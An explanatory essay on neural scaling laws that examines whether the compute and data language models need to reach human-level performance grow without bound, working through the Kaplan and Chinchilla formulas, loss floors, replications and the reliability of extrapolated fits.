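# Do compute and data requirements grow without bound as language models approach human level?

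## What scaling curves measure, and the argument that human level is out of reach

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and by choosing one piece after another it can answer questions, write code or draft an essay. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text with more computation. The gains follow smooth curves that flatten, so each further improvement takes more resources than the one before. Some people conclude that the models will keep getting closer to human performance without ever reaching it, much as an object with mass can approach the speed of light but would need unlimited energy to reach it. Whether that follows depends on what the curves measure and where human performance lies on them.

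### The quantities on the axes

The size of a model is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a set of web text with 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token. DeepMind's Chinchilla, described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

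The vertical axis usually shows loss, the model's average surprise at the token that came next. If the model gave that token probability p, the surprise is −ln p, measured in nats. A model that gives the true token a probability of 0.5 at one position and 0.25 at the next has surprises of 0.69 and 1.39, which average to a loss of 1.04 nats per token. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. Here it is about 2.8, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

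Loss cannot fall to zero on text that is partly unpredictable. Take a "text" that records tosses of a fair coin. The best possible predictor gives heads and tails 0.5 each and has a loss of 0.69 nats for ever. That is the floor, or irreducible loss. A worse predictor that always gives heads 0.8 has a loss of 0.92, and the difference of 0.22 (before rounding) is its reducible loss, the part that learning can remove. Hoffmann and colleagues built this division into their formula:

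L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the lower limit on the loss, which they expect to correspond to the entropy of natural text, the randomness that even an ideal predictor could not predict. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

Both shrinking terms are power laws, meaning that multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law without a floor and found that doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. At that rate, halving the loss takes about thirteen doublings, or roughly nine thousand times as many parameters. They added that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero loss.

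Numbers that span this wide a range need a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. A pure power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Whether a reader sees steady progress or a stall therefore depends on the choice of axes, and much of the disagreement about scaling starts with that choice.

### Three curves that can look alike

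The table shows three invented cases in which the score on a task depends only on compute, measured in arbitrary units. When the compute requirement is unbounded, each tenfold increase in compute halves the gap between the score and a limit of 100. When the requirement is steep, each tenfold increase adds 20 points, without limit. When the score flattens, each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four, and the last two columns show the same system on an easy test and a hard one.

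| Compute | Unbounded cost | Steep cost | Easy test, % | Hard test, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 75 | 40 | 80 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 87.5 | 60 | 94 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 93.8 | 80 | 98.5 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 96.9 | 100 | 99.6 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 98.4 | 120 | 99.9 | 80 |

A score of 100 is out of reach at every budget only in the unbounded case. Even there, any score below 100 takes a finite budget, about 21,000 units for 95 and about 4.4 million for 99. The curve in the steep case reaches 100 at 100,000 units and keeps rising. But on a linear axis that ends at 100,000, it rises to 80 in the first tenth of the chart and gains the last 20 points over the other nine tenths, so it seems to be approaching a ceiling. The difference is visible on a logarithmic axis, where the steep curve becomes a straight line while the unbounded curve stays bent.

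The score on the easy test levels off whichever axis is used, because it cannot exceed 100%. The system itself improves at the same rate throughout, but this is visible only on the hard test.

When writers on scaling describe progress as slowing, they often mean that each further gain takes much more compute. *The Three AI Pills*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that, as a rough approximation, intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute, and that this "does not look like a process with an asymptote" (a level that a curve approaches but never reaches). In *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, the essayist Gwern Branwen would reserve the phrase "diminishing returns" for results worse than the known power laws predict, since returns to scale have diminished all along.

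Real data can also leave the shape of the curve open. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes half the time. METR found that this horizon had grown exponentially since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's figures for fifteen leading models, the latest from November 2025. Their curve fitted the points more closely than METR's exponential did, and it had already passed its steepest point, in June 2025. But it had one more adjustable parameter, and they tuned it to the same error measure they used to compare the two curves, whereas METR had not tuned its exponential to that measure. They concede that data alone cannot rule out either shape. Their curve also plots progress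 against release date, so a plateau would not directly show how much compute the next step needs.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument that human level is out of reach has four premises:

1. As compute and data grow, performance approaches a limit.
2. The cost of approaching that limit is unbounded: it exceeds every finite amount.
3. The limit lies at human level.
4. No change of method, data or measure moves the limit.

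The conclusion needs all four premises. Without premise 1, there is nothing for models to approach. Without premise 2, enough compute and data would get them there. Premise 3 has to hold almost exactly, because if the limit were even slightly above human level, models could reach human level with a finite amount of compute and data. If the limit were below human level, the conclusion would be different and bleaker, because models would stall short of human level and the comparison with the speed of light would no longer fit. Without premise 4, the conclusion would apply only to one way of building models.

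If the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues holds at every scale, the first two premises are true of loss, because the loss stays above E for every finite model and every finite body of text. A stronger version of the argument starts from the supply of text. If D is fixed in the formula and the model grows, the parameter term vanishes but the data term stays, so the loss settles above the floor. If the floor were 2.0 and the data term 0.1, no model of any size would get below 2.1. If human-level work then required a loss of 2.05, no amount of compute would be enough. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* describes the same pattern, in which enlarging models on a constant dataset can deliver the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) of well-balanced scaling before reaching a plateau.

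For premise 3, the defender can point out that people wrote the text, so a model that matched it perfectly would write as people do, and the training objective would not reward it for writing better. For premise 4, the defender argues that the proposed ways out have narrow uses. Programs that learn by playing against themselves need a clear signal of success, which Go provides and most intellectual work does not. The argument is coherent and none of its parts is silly, but each is a factual claim that could be false.

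### Who asserts which premise

Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023) gives the fullest statement of the sceptical case, though Patel does not share it. The essay is a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP, about a billion times the training compute of the largest models of the day, and a hundred thousand times more data than seems to exist. The compute estimate is large but finite, so this part of the case contradicts premise 2.

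The Skeptic also claims that models which reason poorly after 20,000 human years' worth of reading are not generalising at all, and that no amount of jet fuel will take an airplane to the moon. This implies a limit below human level, whereas premise 3 places the limit at human level. The Skeptic accepts nearly all of premise 4, saying that a new architecture is "extremely unlikely" to help and that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful attempts) adds abilities a model did not already have. Patel was writing before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, which Ge and colleagues treat as the start of explicit training in step-by-step reasoning. Patel's own estimate was a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040. He also thought that a model at the irreducible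 loss could automate most cognitive labour, which places this loss floor at or beyond human level.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closest to asserting the whole argument. The post argues against runaway self-improvement. Its author, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, argues that growth in AI will follow an S-curve and that the limits will take hold once AI reaches "our level of knowledge, give or take a magnitude". That is premise 1 and a loose form of premise 3. It is loose because the upper limit, as described near the end of the post, is a very intelligent person who keeps all of human knowledge in their head, which no one has ever done.

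The post argues that models need exponentially more data for linear gains, which is the steep-cost curve again, and that the last steps will take much longer than the first. Neither claim amounts to premise 2. On premise 4, the post argues that better algorithms, simulation and machine-generated data would each help only a little. One commenter replied that more efficient algorithms must exist, because people learn from far less text than models do. The author answered that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance, but called the section on algorithms the weakest and agreed that researchers would probably find a better algorithm.

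Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, makes a claim about the pace of AI progress. The working assumption in his conversation with Ajeya Cotra, Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, is that a dependable product, such as a travel-booking agent, needs heavy training on that application. Narayanan names results that would count against his view, including significant generalisation from games to open-ended tasks. He is not asserting premise 4, because he can say which discoveries would lift the speed limit, and a speed limit does not imply a highest attainable level.

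Other writers take up single premises. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, suggested in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* (2024) that language models may be approaching a plateau, which is a tentative version of premise 1. Ge and colleagues expect a plateau unless new breakthroughs arrive, so they accept premise 1 only if premise 4 holds, which they leave open. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* ("FOOM" is forum slang for runaway self-improvement) argues that extrapolating beyond the range of human examples gets increasingly hard. But it grants that models might simulate people with an IQ of about 240, which contradicts premise 3. The complete argument therefore combines claims from different writers, and evidence against it does not necessarily count against everyone who doubts scaling.

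### Which humans, on which task

Premise 3 has no definite meaning until someone specifies whose level "human level" refers to. It could be that of the average person, a trained expert, the best person alive, or a team with months to work and every tool it wants, and these can be very far apart. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale on which the difficulty of a task is −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed at it. If the base B is 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in 100,000 can do is at level 5. The paper's values for p are estimates, since they come from asking a language model to extrapolate from existing tests to the whole world, but the scale shows that human ability spans several levels, with success at each level ten times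 rarer than at the one below.

Whether a model has reached human level depends on the task as much as on the group of people it is compared with. Romero and colleagues cite results on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, where domain experts average about 70% and leading models score 85 to 88%. They also cite evaluations of agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, in which the best agents reached only 50 to 70% of human performance. Patel's Skeptic concedes that models already beat people at predicting the next token, which is the only task the loss curves measure.

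In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, using the same tasks and tools for both. They distinguish a system that beats the sample median on ten cognitive faculties from one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. Using the best score in the sample would be a stricter test, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

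Expert baselines need the same care. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited and what the experts were expert in. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, shows how much such details can affect a baseline. Its organisers recruited 24 researchers and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the relevant field. At least two researchers attempted every task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. If a single expert had a 50% chance of solving a task, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed 75% of the time. The researchers also used a language model, Opus 4.8, to write their code, so the baseline measures experts working with an AI system.

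In the unbounded-cost column of the table above, matching a group of people who score 75 takes 100 units of compute, and matching a group who score 99 takes 4.4 million. On the same curve, no finite amount of compute is enough to match a group who score exactly 100.

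## The floor of the loss curve and the cost of approaching it

Premises 1 and 2 are that performance approaches a limit and that the compute and data needed to approach it grow without bound. They are closest to true for loss, the quantity that training directly reduces. Loss also follows published formulas, so anyone can calculate how much compute and data a given improvement would require. Of the two best-known formulas, published in 2020 and 2022, only the later one includes a limit.

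### A law without a floor and a law with one

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out the tables that turn tokens into numbers) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. When only one resource was scarce, loss fell as a power law in that resource. The exponent was 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute that is well divided between the two. The law for compute is

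L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰ times the compute, which is about a million. The formula has no floor, so every loss above zero has a finite price.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten eventually, and they found a contradiction in their own results that showed where the law had to break down. In their most efficient training runs, data grew only in proportion to about C^0.26, where C is compute. At that rate, the law for data limits the fall in loss to about C^−0.03, but the law for compute predicts that loss falls as C^−0.050, so the predicted loss eventually drops below the limit. They estimated that this happens near 10²⁴ FLOP and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, give or take a factor of ten in the numbers, and conjectured that 1.7 might be roughly the entropy of language.

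Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they trained models of several sizes at each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and looked for the size with the lowest loss at each budget. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should increase about 3.2 times. For the same increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens.

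The disagreement came largely from how the earlier team trained its models. During training, adjustments to the parameters get smaller according to a schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for runs of every length, so the loss partway through a long run was higher than it would have been at the end of a run planned to stop there. This distorted their estimate of how much additional data helps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise traces the error to extrapolating from early stages of training. Many of the 2020 models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

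Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla on the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. According to the survey, the team's rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a fixed training budget, but many developers now train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheaper to run.

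With its fitted constants, the 2022 formula is

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For Chinchilla, the parameter term is 0.08 and the data term is 0.16, which add to the floor to give a loss of 1.94. For Gopher, the terms are 0.05 and 0.25, and the loss is 1.99. Gopher's extra parameters lower its loss by less than its smaller training set raises it. The floor makes up most of the loss for both models, and 87% of it for Chinchilla.

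### The price of a lower loss

Training takes C = 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. Putting D = C/(6N) into the formula leaves the reducible loss, R, as a function of model size alone:

R = A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second rises. R is lowest where its derivative is zero, and that condition simplifies to

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

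At the best split, the data term is always α/β = 1.2 times the parameter term, so halving their sum requires halving both. That takes 2^(1/0.34) = 7.7 times the parameters and 2^(1/0.28) = 11.9 times the tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises about 91-fold.

In general, cutting R by a factor k multiplies compute by k^(1/α + 1/β). Turned round, this says that

R ∝ C^−γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β) = 0.0952/0.62 ≈ 0.154

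and solving for compute gives the cost of any target loss:

C = 6 × (814/(L − 1.69))^6.51

The figure of 814 follows from the fitted A, B, α and β. A tenfold cut in reducible loss takes 873 times the parameters and 3,728 times the tokens, or about 3.3 million times the compute. The published exponents have only two decimal places. Rounding alone could put the compute multiplier for halving reducible loss anywhere from about 85 to 98, so it can only be given as "about 90".

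The table starts from Chinchilla's compute budget, divided in the way the formula recommends.

| Loss | Reducible loss | Compute, FLOP | Multiple of the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.93 | 0.24 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1 |
| 1.81 | 0.12 | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 91 |
| 1.75 | 0.06 | 4.9 × 10²⁷ | 8,300 |
| 1.714 | 0.024 | 1.9 × 10³⁰ | 3.3 million |
| 1.6924 | 0.0024 | 6.2 × 10³⁶ | 11 trillion |
| 1.69 | 0 | no finite amount | none |

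If the formula is right, premise 2 holds only at a loss of exactly 1.69, the floor. Any loss above that can be reached with finite compute and data, although the losses in the lower rows of the table are far beyond any budget and would require thousands of times more fresh text than Chinchilla used.

The formula does not include human performance, because its five constants come only from the losses of language models on text. A defender of premise 3 has to show separately that human-level work requires a loss of 1.69. If a loss of 1.75 is enough, the requirements are those in the third row.

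### What the floor measures

Hoffmann and colleagues take E to be the entropy of the text, which is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. Any other predictor's loss is that entropy plus its KL divergence, which measures how far its probabilities are from the true ones. In the coin example, the KL divergence is the reducible loss of 0.22 nats.

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) interpreted the floor of their fitted curves as an estimate of entropy and the reducible loss as an estimate of KL divergence. This assumes that an infinitely large model of the same kind, trained on infinite data, would match the true probabilities exactly. If it would not, the fitted floor is higher than the entropy, and a different kind of model could get below that floor.

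Their best evidence that real models can get close to a floor comes from models trained to predict photographs, shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, one colour value at a time. The fitted floor was 602 nats per image when they extrapolated in compute and 599 when they extrapolated in data. Models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats of it. By their fits, getting within one nat would take 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than Chinchilla's training used. The compute needed is still finite but impractical for the same photographs at 16 × 16 pixels (1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP) and 32 × 32 pixels (2.3 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP).

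In 2020 Henighan and colleagues could not obtain a meaningful floor for language, even with their largest models. The value of 1.69 came two years later and remains disputed. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit, challenges its published confidence intervals. Even a perfectly measured E would depend on the text, how the text is cut into tokens and how much of it the model can see at once, so it would not be a constant of the English language.

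Some kinds of text are more predictable than others. Hoffmann and colleagues report Chinchilla's loss on 19 collections of text, in bits per byte so that tokenisation does not affect the comparison. The loss ranges from 0.337 on computer code to 1.111 on a set of mathematics problems. These figures include reducible loss, so the floor for that code is below 0.337 bits per byte. Adding more code to the training mix lowers the average floor without making the model better at prose.

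The floor is measured per token, so it depends on the tokeniser. If a text has 1.4 tokens per word and a floor of 1.69 nats per token, its floor is 2.37 nats per word. A tokeniser that splits the same text into two tokens per word would give a floor of 1.18 nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues expected a change of tokeniser to rescale the whole loss in this way, so they attached no fundamental meaning to constants such as C₀.

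Context matters because earlier text helps to predict what comes next. A name on page one of a story makes the same name easier to predict on page ten, but only for a model whose context window, the stretch of text it can take into account, reaches back that far. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg, working from Claude Shannon's 1951 data on how predictable English is, proposed that this gain from context shrinks as a power law. Writing Hₙ for the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it, one form of Hilberg's hypothesis is

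Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^−g

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) estimated g by training models and recording how their loss fell as the context grew. They found that g was 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. At 0.265, halving the gap between Hₙ and H∞ takes about fourteen times as much context.

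The E in the 2022 formula applies to models with a fixed maximum context, so on this hypothesis E is higher than H∞, and a longer context window would lower E. The hypothesis does not give a value for H∞. Cagnetta and colleagues do not estimate one either, since the plots that test their theory rescale the whole loss without first subtracting a floor.

A fitted floor is also not always an entropy. Henighan and colleagues tested models on mathematics problems harder than those used in training. Each problem had one correct answer, so the entropy of the answers was zero, but the fitted floor was 0.14 nats per token in the fit over compute and 0.28 in the fit over model size. If the fits were right, more compute and parameters would not have removed this remaining loss, but training on harder problems might have.

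### Where the exponents come from

The compute required grows without bound as the loss approaches its floor, and the exponents determine how fast it grows. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that theory for simpler cases gives an exponent of 0.5 for both terms. If language models achieved that, γ would be 0.25. Halving the reducible loss would then take 16 times the compute instead of about 90 times, and a tenfold cut would take 10,000 times instead of 3.3 million. They urged researchers to look for models and training methods with larger exponents.

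Cagnetta and colleagues give the most specific answer so far for the case where only data is scarce. Their derivation starts from the way the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. For tokens n places apart, it falls as n^−c, and they measured c at 0.88 in TinyStories and 0.94 in Wikipedia.

A model trained on P tokens sees this correlation through sampling noise, which shrinks as 1/√P. It can use a token n places back only if the correlation at that distance stands out from the noise, and the greatest usable distance therefore grows as P^(1/2c). If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its remaining error comes from the context that it cannot yet use. By Hilberg's hypothesis that error is proportional to the distance raised to the power −g, so the reducible loss falls as

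P^(−g/2c)

For TinyStories, four times the data halves the noise, which extends the usable distance by a factor of 2.2 and cuts the reducible loss by 23%. The predicted exponents are 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for Wikipedia. Cagnetta and colleagues then trained models from scratch on increasing amounts of each text. They had not tuned any part of the theory to the resulting curves, and the measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the margins of error over most of the range.

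If the theory is right, the slope of the curve reflects how quickly the connections within a text fade with distance. It would be the same whether the best human predictor was much better or much worse than the model. The tests were small, however. The usable distance reached only a few tens of tokens, about a few sentences, while current models train on trillions of tokens and have context windows of 100,000 or more. The theory also does not predict the exponent for parameters, and it depends on fast learning within the usable distance, which shallow networks do not achieve. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that some undiscovered design might have a larger exponent than the ones they derived.

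One rival family of theories explains the power law by treating knowledge as many separate pieces, a few common and most rare. A model learns the common pieces first, and each later piece comes up less often, so the gains shrink as a power law. But other researchers have obtained power laws from artificial data without this uneven mix, so the cause can't be inferred from the shape of the curve alone. In some studies, careful selection of training data made error fall faster than a power law.

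*Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws* (Bi and Calhoun, 2025) ties the exponent to redundancy in the data, so that more redundant data gives slower progress. Bi and Calhoun prove this for kernel regression, an older method whose features stay fixed during training, and extend it to language models with further assumptions. As written, the proof also assumes that the variation in the data is spread so widely that its total is infinite, but the stated exponent follows only if the spread is narrower. The proof is weaker support than a theory whose predictions have been tested on language models trained on real text.

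### Ord's scaling paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the scaling laws are evidence of poor scaling, though people in the industry cite them as grounds for optimism. He defines accuracy as one divided by loss. Under the 2020 law, loss falls as compute^−0.050, so compute must rise as the 20th power of accuracy. By the same reasoning, data must rise as roughly the 11th power and parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists seldom encounter powers above 3 and would rarely call a problem with a power of 20 tractable.

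Ord adds that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times their predecessor's compute, and he would expect anything given 70 times the resources to improve visibly. He considers the 2022 results even worse. On a log-log chart, the best loss for each compute budget bends away from a straight line, so the compute required grows faster than any fixed power of accuracy.

Ord's arithmetic is correct, and the compute required rises steeply. But the 20th power of a finite number is finite, so the paradox does not support premise 2, and Ord does not claim that it does. He attributes the industry's enthusiasm to the room it had to increase spending and to benefits large enough to justify very high costs.

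The figure of 20 is less reliable than it looks because it comes from measuring loss from zero. With a floor of 1.69, Ord's accuracy measure can never exceed 1/1.69, or about 0.59. On the 2022 formula, the power that links compute to accuracy is 6.51 × L/(L − 1.69), where L is the loss. It rises from about 15 at a loss of 3 to about 52 at a loss of 1.93. This supports Ord's remark that the later results look worse on his measure, but much of the increase reflects unpredictability in the text that no model could overcome.

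Kaplan and colleagues had already described a thought experiment in which adding random tokens to the text raises every model's loss by the same amount without making any of them less capable. If the random tokens added 1.69 nats to the average loss, the power at the last point above would rise from 52 to 98. They suggested measuring the distance to the noise floor instead of the loss itself, and warned that even a small decrease in that distance might mean a large gain in quality.

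If accuracy is redefined as 1/(L − E), compute rises as the 6.5th power of accuracy along the whole curve. The bend that Ord noticed disappears, because in the 2022 formula the floor causes it. Doubling this kind of accuracy still takes about 90 times the compute, compared with 8 times for a cubic problem, so Ord is right that the returns are poor, though they are much less poor than the 20th power implies.

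Neither version of accuracy measures how useful a model is. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens don't affect whether an answer is right. Suppose one token in a thousand does, and a better model raises the probability of the correct token there from 0.5 to 0.99. The average loss falls by only 0.0007 nats, about 0.3% of Chinchilla's reducible loss, but the model goes from being right half the time to being right nearly always. Loss can also fall without making a model more useful, for instance if the model gets better at predicting which of two synonyms a writer will choose.

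Henighan and colleagues saw something similar when they took models trained to predict 32 × 32 images and trained them further to name the object in a picture. Beyond about ten million parameters, the prediction loss was close to its floor and barely improved with model size, but the error rate at naming objects kept falling along the same power law. Evidently, the models learned much of what they needed to recognise objects while reducing the small remaining part of the prediction loss.

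Loss is still informative about ability. In the same team's work on mathematics, models of different sizes that had reached the same training loss did about equally well on new problems, including harder ones. But loss doesn't show how much more useful a model becomes with each nat of improvement, and Ord acknowledges this when he writes that financial returns may grow very quickly with technical quality. If they grow fast enough, each 90-fold increase in compute could pay for itself even as the curve flattens.

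## How far a fitted curve can be trusted beyond its data

The compute and data needed to reach a very low loss depend on where the floor is, and the runs behind the 2022 formula did not come near it. The largest of the nine compute budgets that Hoffmann and colleagues compared was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At that budget, their formula gives a best loss of 2.20, half a nat above the floor of 1.69. The floor is therefore an extrapolation, and a small change in how the formula is fitted can change it substantially.

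### Two floors from one set of experiments

No measurement shows how much of a training run's loss is floor and how much is reducible. Raising the floor in a fitted curve leaves less reducible loss at every point. As long as the data stay far from the floor, a larger exponent can offset nearly all of that change, so curves with different floors can fit the data almost equally well.

This happened with the 2022 formula itself. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI refitted it. They did not have the original losses, so they read them off a chart in which the colour of each dot represented a loss, with a precision of about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and left out five that had very few training tokens for their size. The first line below is the original formula with its unrounded constants, and the second is the replication:

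L(N, D) = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Suppose a developer always splits compute in the best way. Between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the reducible loss falls from 1.33 to 0.51 nats in the original and from 1.22 to 0.40 in the replication. With the floors added back, total loss falls from 3.02 to 2.20 in the original and from 3.03 to 2.22 in the replication. The two curves stay within 0.02 nats of each other over this range, even though their floors are 0.12 nats apart.

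Below a loss of about 2.2, they separate. The table gives the compute that each formula requires at its own best split.

| Target loss | Original fit, FLOP | Replication, FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 9.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.1 |
| 2.10 | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.1 × 10²² | 1.7 |
| 1.95 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 6 |
| 1.85 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 630 |
| 1.80 | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | no finite amount | none |

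Under the original fit, reaching a loss of 1.80 requires about 365 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. Using the rounded constants raises the compute required to 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a forum post that rewrites the formula in terms of compute alone, also implies a figure near 10²⁶. Under the replication, which fitted a curve to the same experiments, 1.80 is below the lowest loss the curve allows, so no amount of compute or data would be enough.

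The replication is more credible because its formula fits the recovered losses significantly better. The original team also confirmed the cause of the discrepancy, which was a setting that made their fitting program stop before it found the best constants. But the replication does not rule out reaching 1.80. Its estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.76 to 1.88, with 1.80 well inside it. If the error follows a bell curve, there is more than a one-in-four chance that the floor is below 1.80. Restoring the five excluded runs, only 2% of the data, raises the estimate by 0.07 to 1.89, with a standard error of 0.04.

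A blog post with the same main title as the replication, *Chinchilla Scaling*, reported errors in how Besiroglu and colleagues had extracted the data. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later recovered data from the original charts by a separate method. It checked the exponent that determines how the best model size grows with compute, but not the floor. It found the uncertainty in that exponent to be more than forty times as wide as Hoffmann and colleagues had reported, in close agreement with the replication.

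The replication put the exponent at about 0.50, so the advice to increase parameters and tokens at the same rate still holds. It also recovers the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, where the original formula had implied about 70. For models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, however, the replication could only narrow this ratio to between 4 and 40.

### Equally good fits that disagree

Different curves can fit the same training runs well and still disagree widely beyond them. Better software would have prevented the error in the 2022 fit, but it would not remove this problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four real sets of training runs, including Hoffmann and colleagues' own and Meta's runs for Llama 3. They then searched for other constants that fit each set at least as well as the standard result, and kept the two curves with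 the highest and lowest predicted loss at 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the data set, the two curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for the same loss.

Some of that spread comes from poor optimisation. The standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the smallest possible, and a more thorough search usually narrowed the range. But Mlodozeniec and Frei could not search every combination of constants, so the true range may be wider than they found. Each data point also comes from a single training run, and they did not account for random variation between runs.

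To test whether fits disagree because the data are ambiguous or because the optimiser missed the best fit, researchers generated ten synthetic data points between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP, with 2% noise, from a law designed to be hard to identify. They also developed a method for proving how close a fit is to the best possible one. Two curves that both fit within 1% of the best gave estimates 75-fold apart for the compute needed to reach a given loss when extrapolated 300 times beyond the data.

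These points came from two power laws joined at a bend, with the loss falling more slowly after the bend but never reaching a floor. At 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the true loss is about 0.045, while every fit within 1% of the best gives a loss between 0.12 and 0.24, which is possible only if the fitted floor is well above zero. The standard formula has no term for a bend, so the fits reproduced the slowdown by adding a floor that did not exist. Real training runs need not contain such a bend, but an analyst with only those ten points and the usual formula would have reported a floor.

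### How past extrapolations have fared

The best-known success is OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4, described in its 2023 technical report. The team fitted a power law with a floor to models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Soon after the main run began, they accurately predicted its final loss on internal code. The developers of Delphi, an open set of training runs, likewise report that their law remained accurate at 300 times the fitted compute. Delphi is also one of the four sets on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found equally good fits that disagreed at least 14-fold, so one curve can predict accurately even when others that fit the data equally well do not.

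Other tests have gone worse. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests the 2022 formula on runs with up to 1,024 times the compute of the runs used to fit it. The average error was about 0.8% on the fitted runs and 9% on the larger ones, even with the combination of data and fitting method that suited the formula best. At a loss of 2 nats, a 9% error is 0.18 nats, more than the distance between the two floors above. Forecasts evidently don't become unreliable at any standard distance, since OpenAI's worked at 10,000 times the fitted compute and this one failed at about a tenth of that.

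An error in the recommended split between parameters and data also grows the further the curve is extrapolated. For a thousandfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues' advice implies 166 times the parameters and 6 times the tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 advice implies about 32 times as many of each. Developers followed the earlier pattern for two years. Hoffmann and colleagues list five of the largest models of the time, which had between 137 and 530 billion parameters, and none was trained on more than 300 billion tokens.

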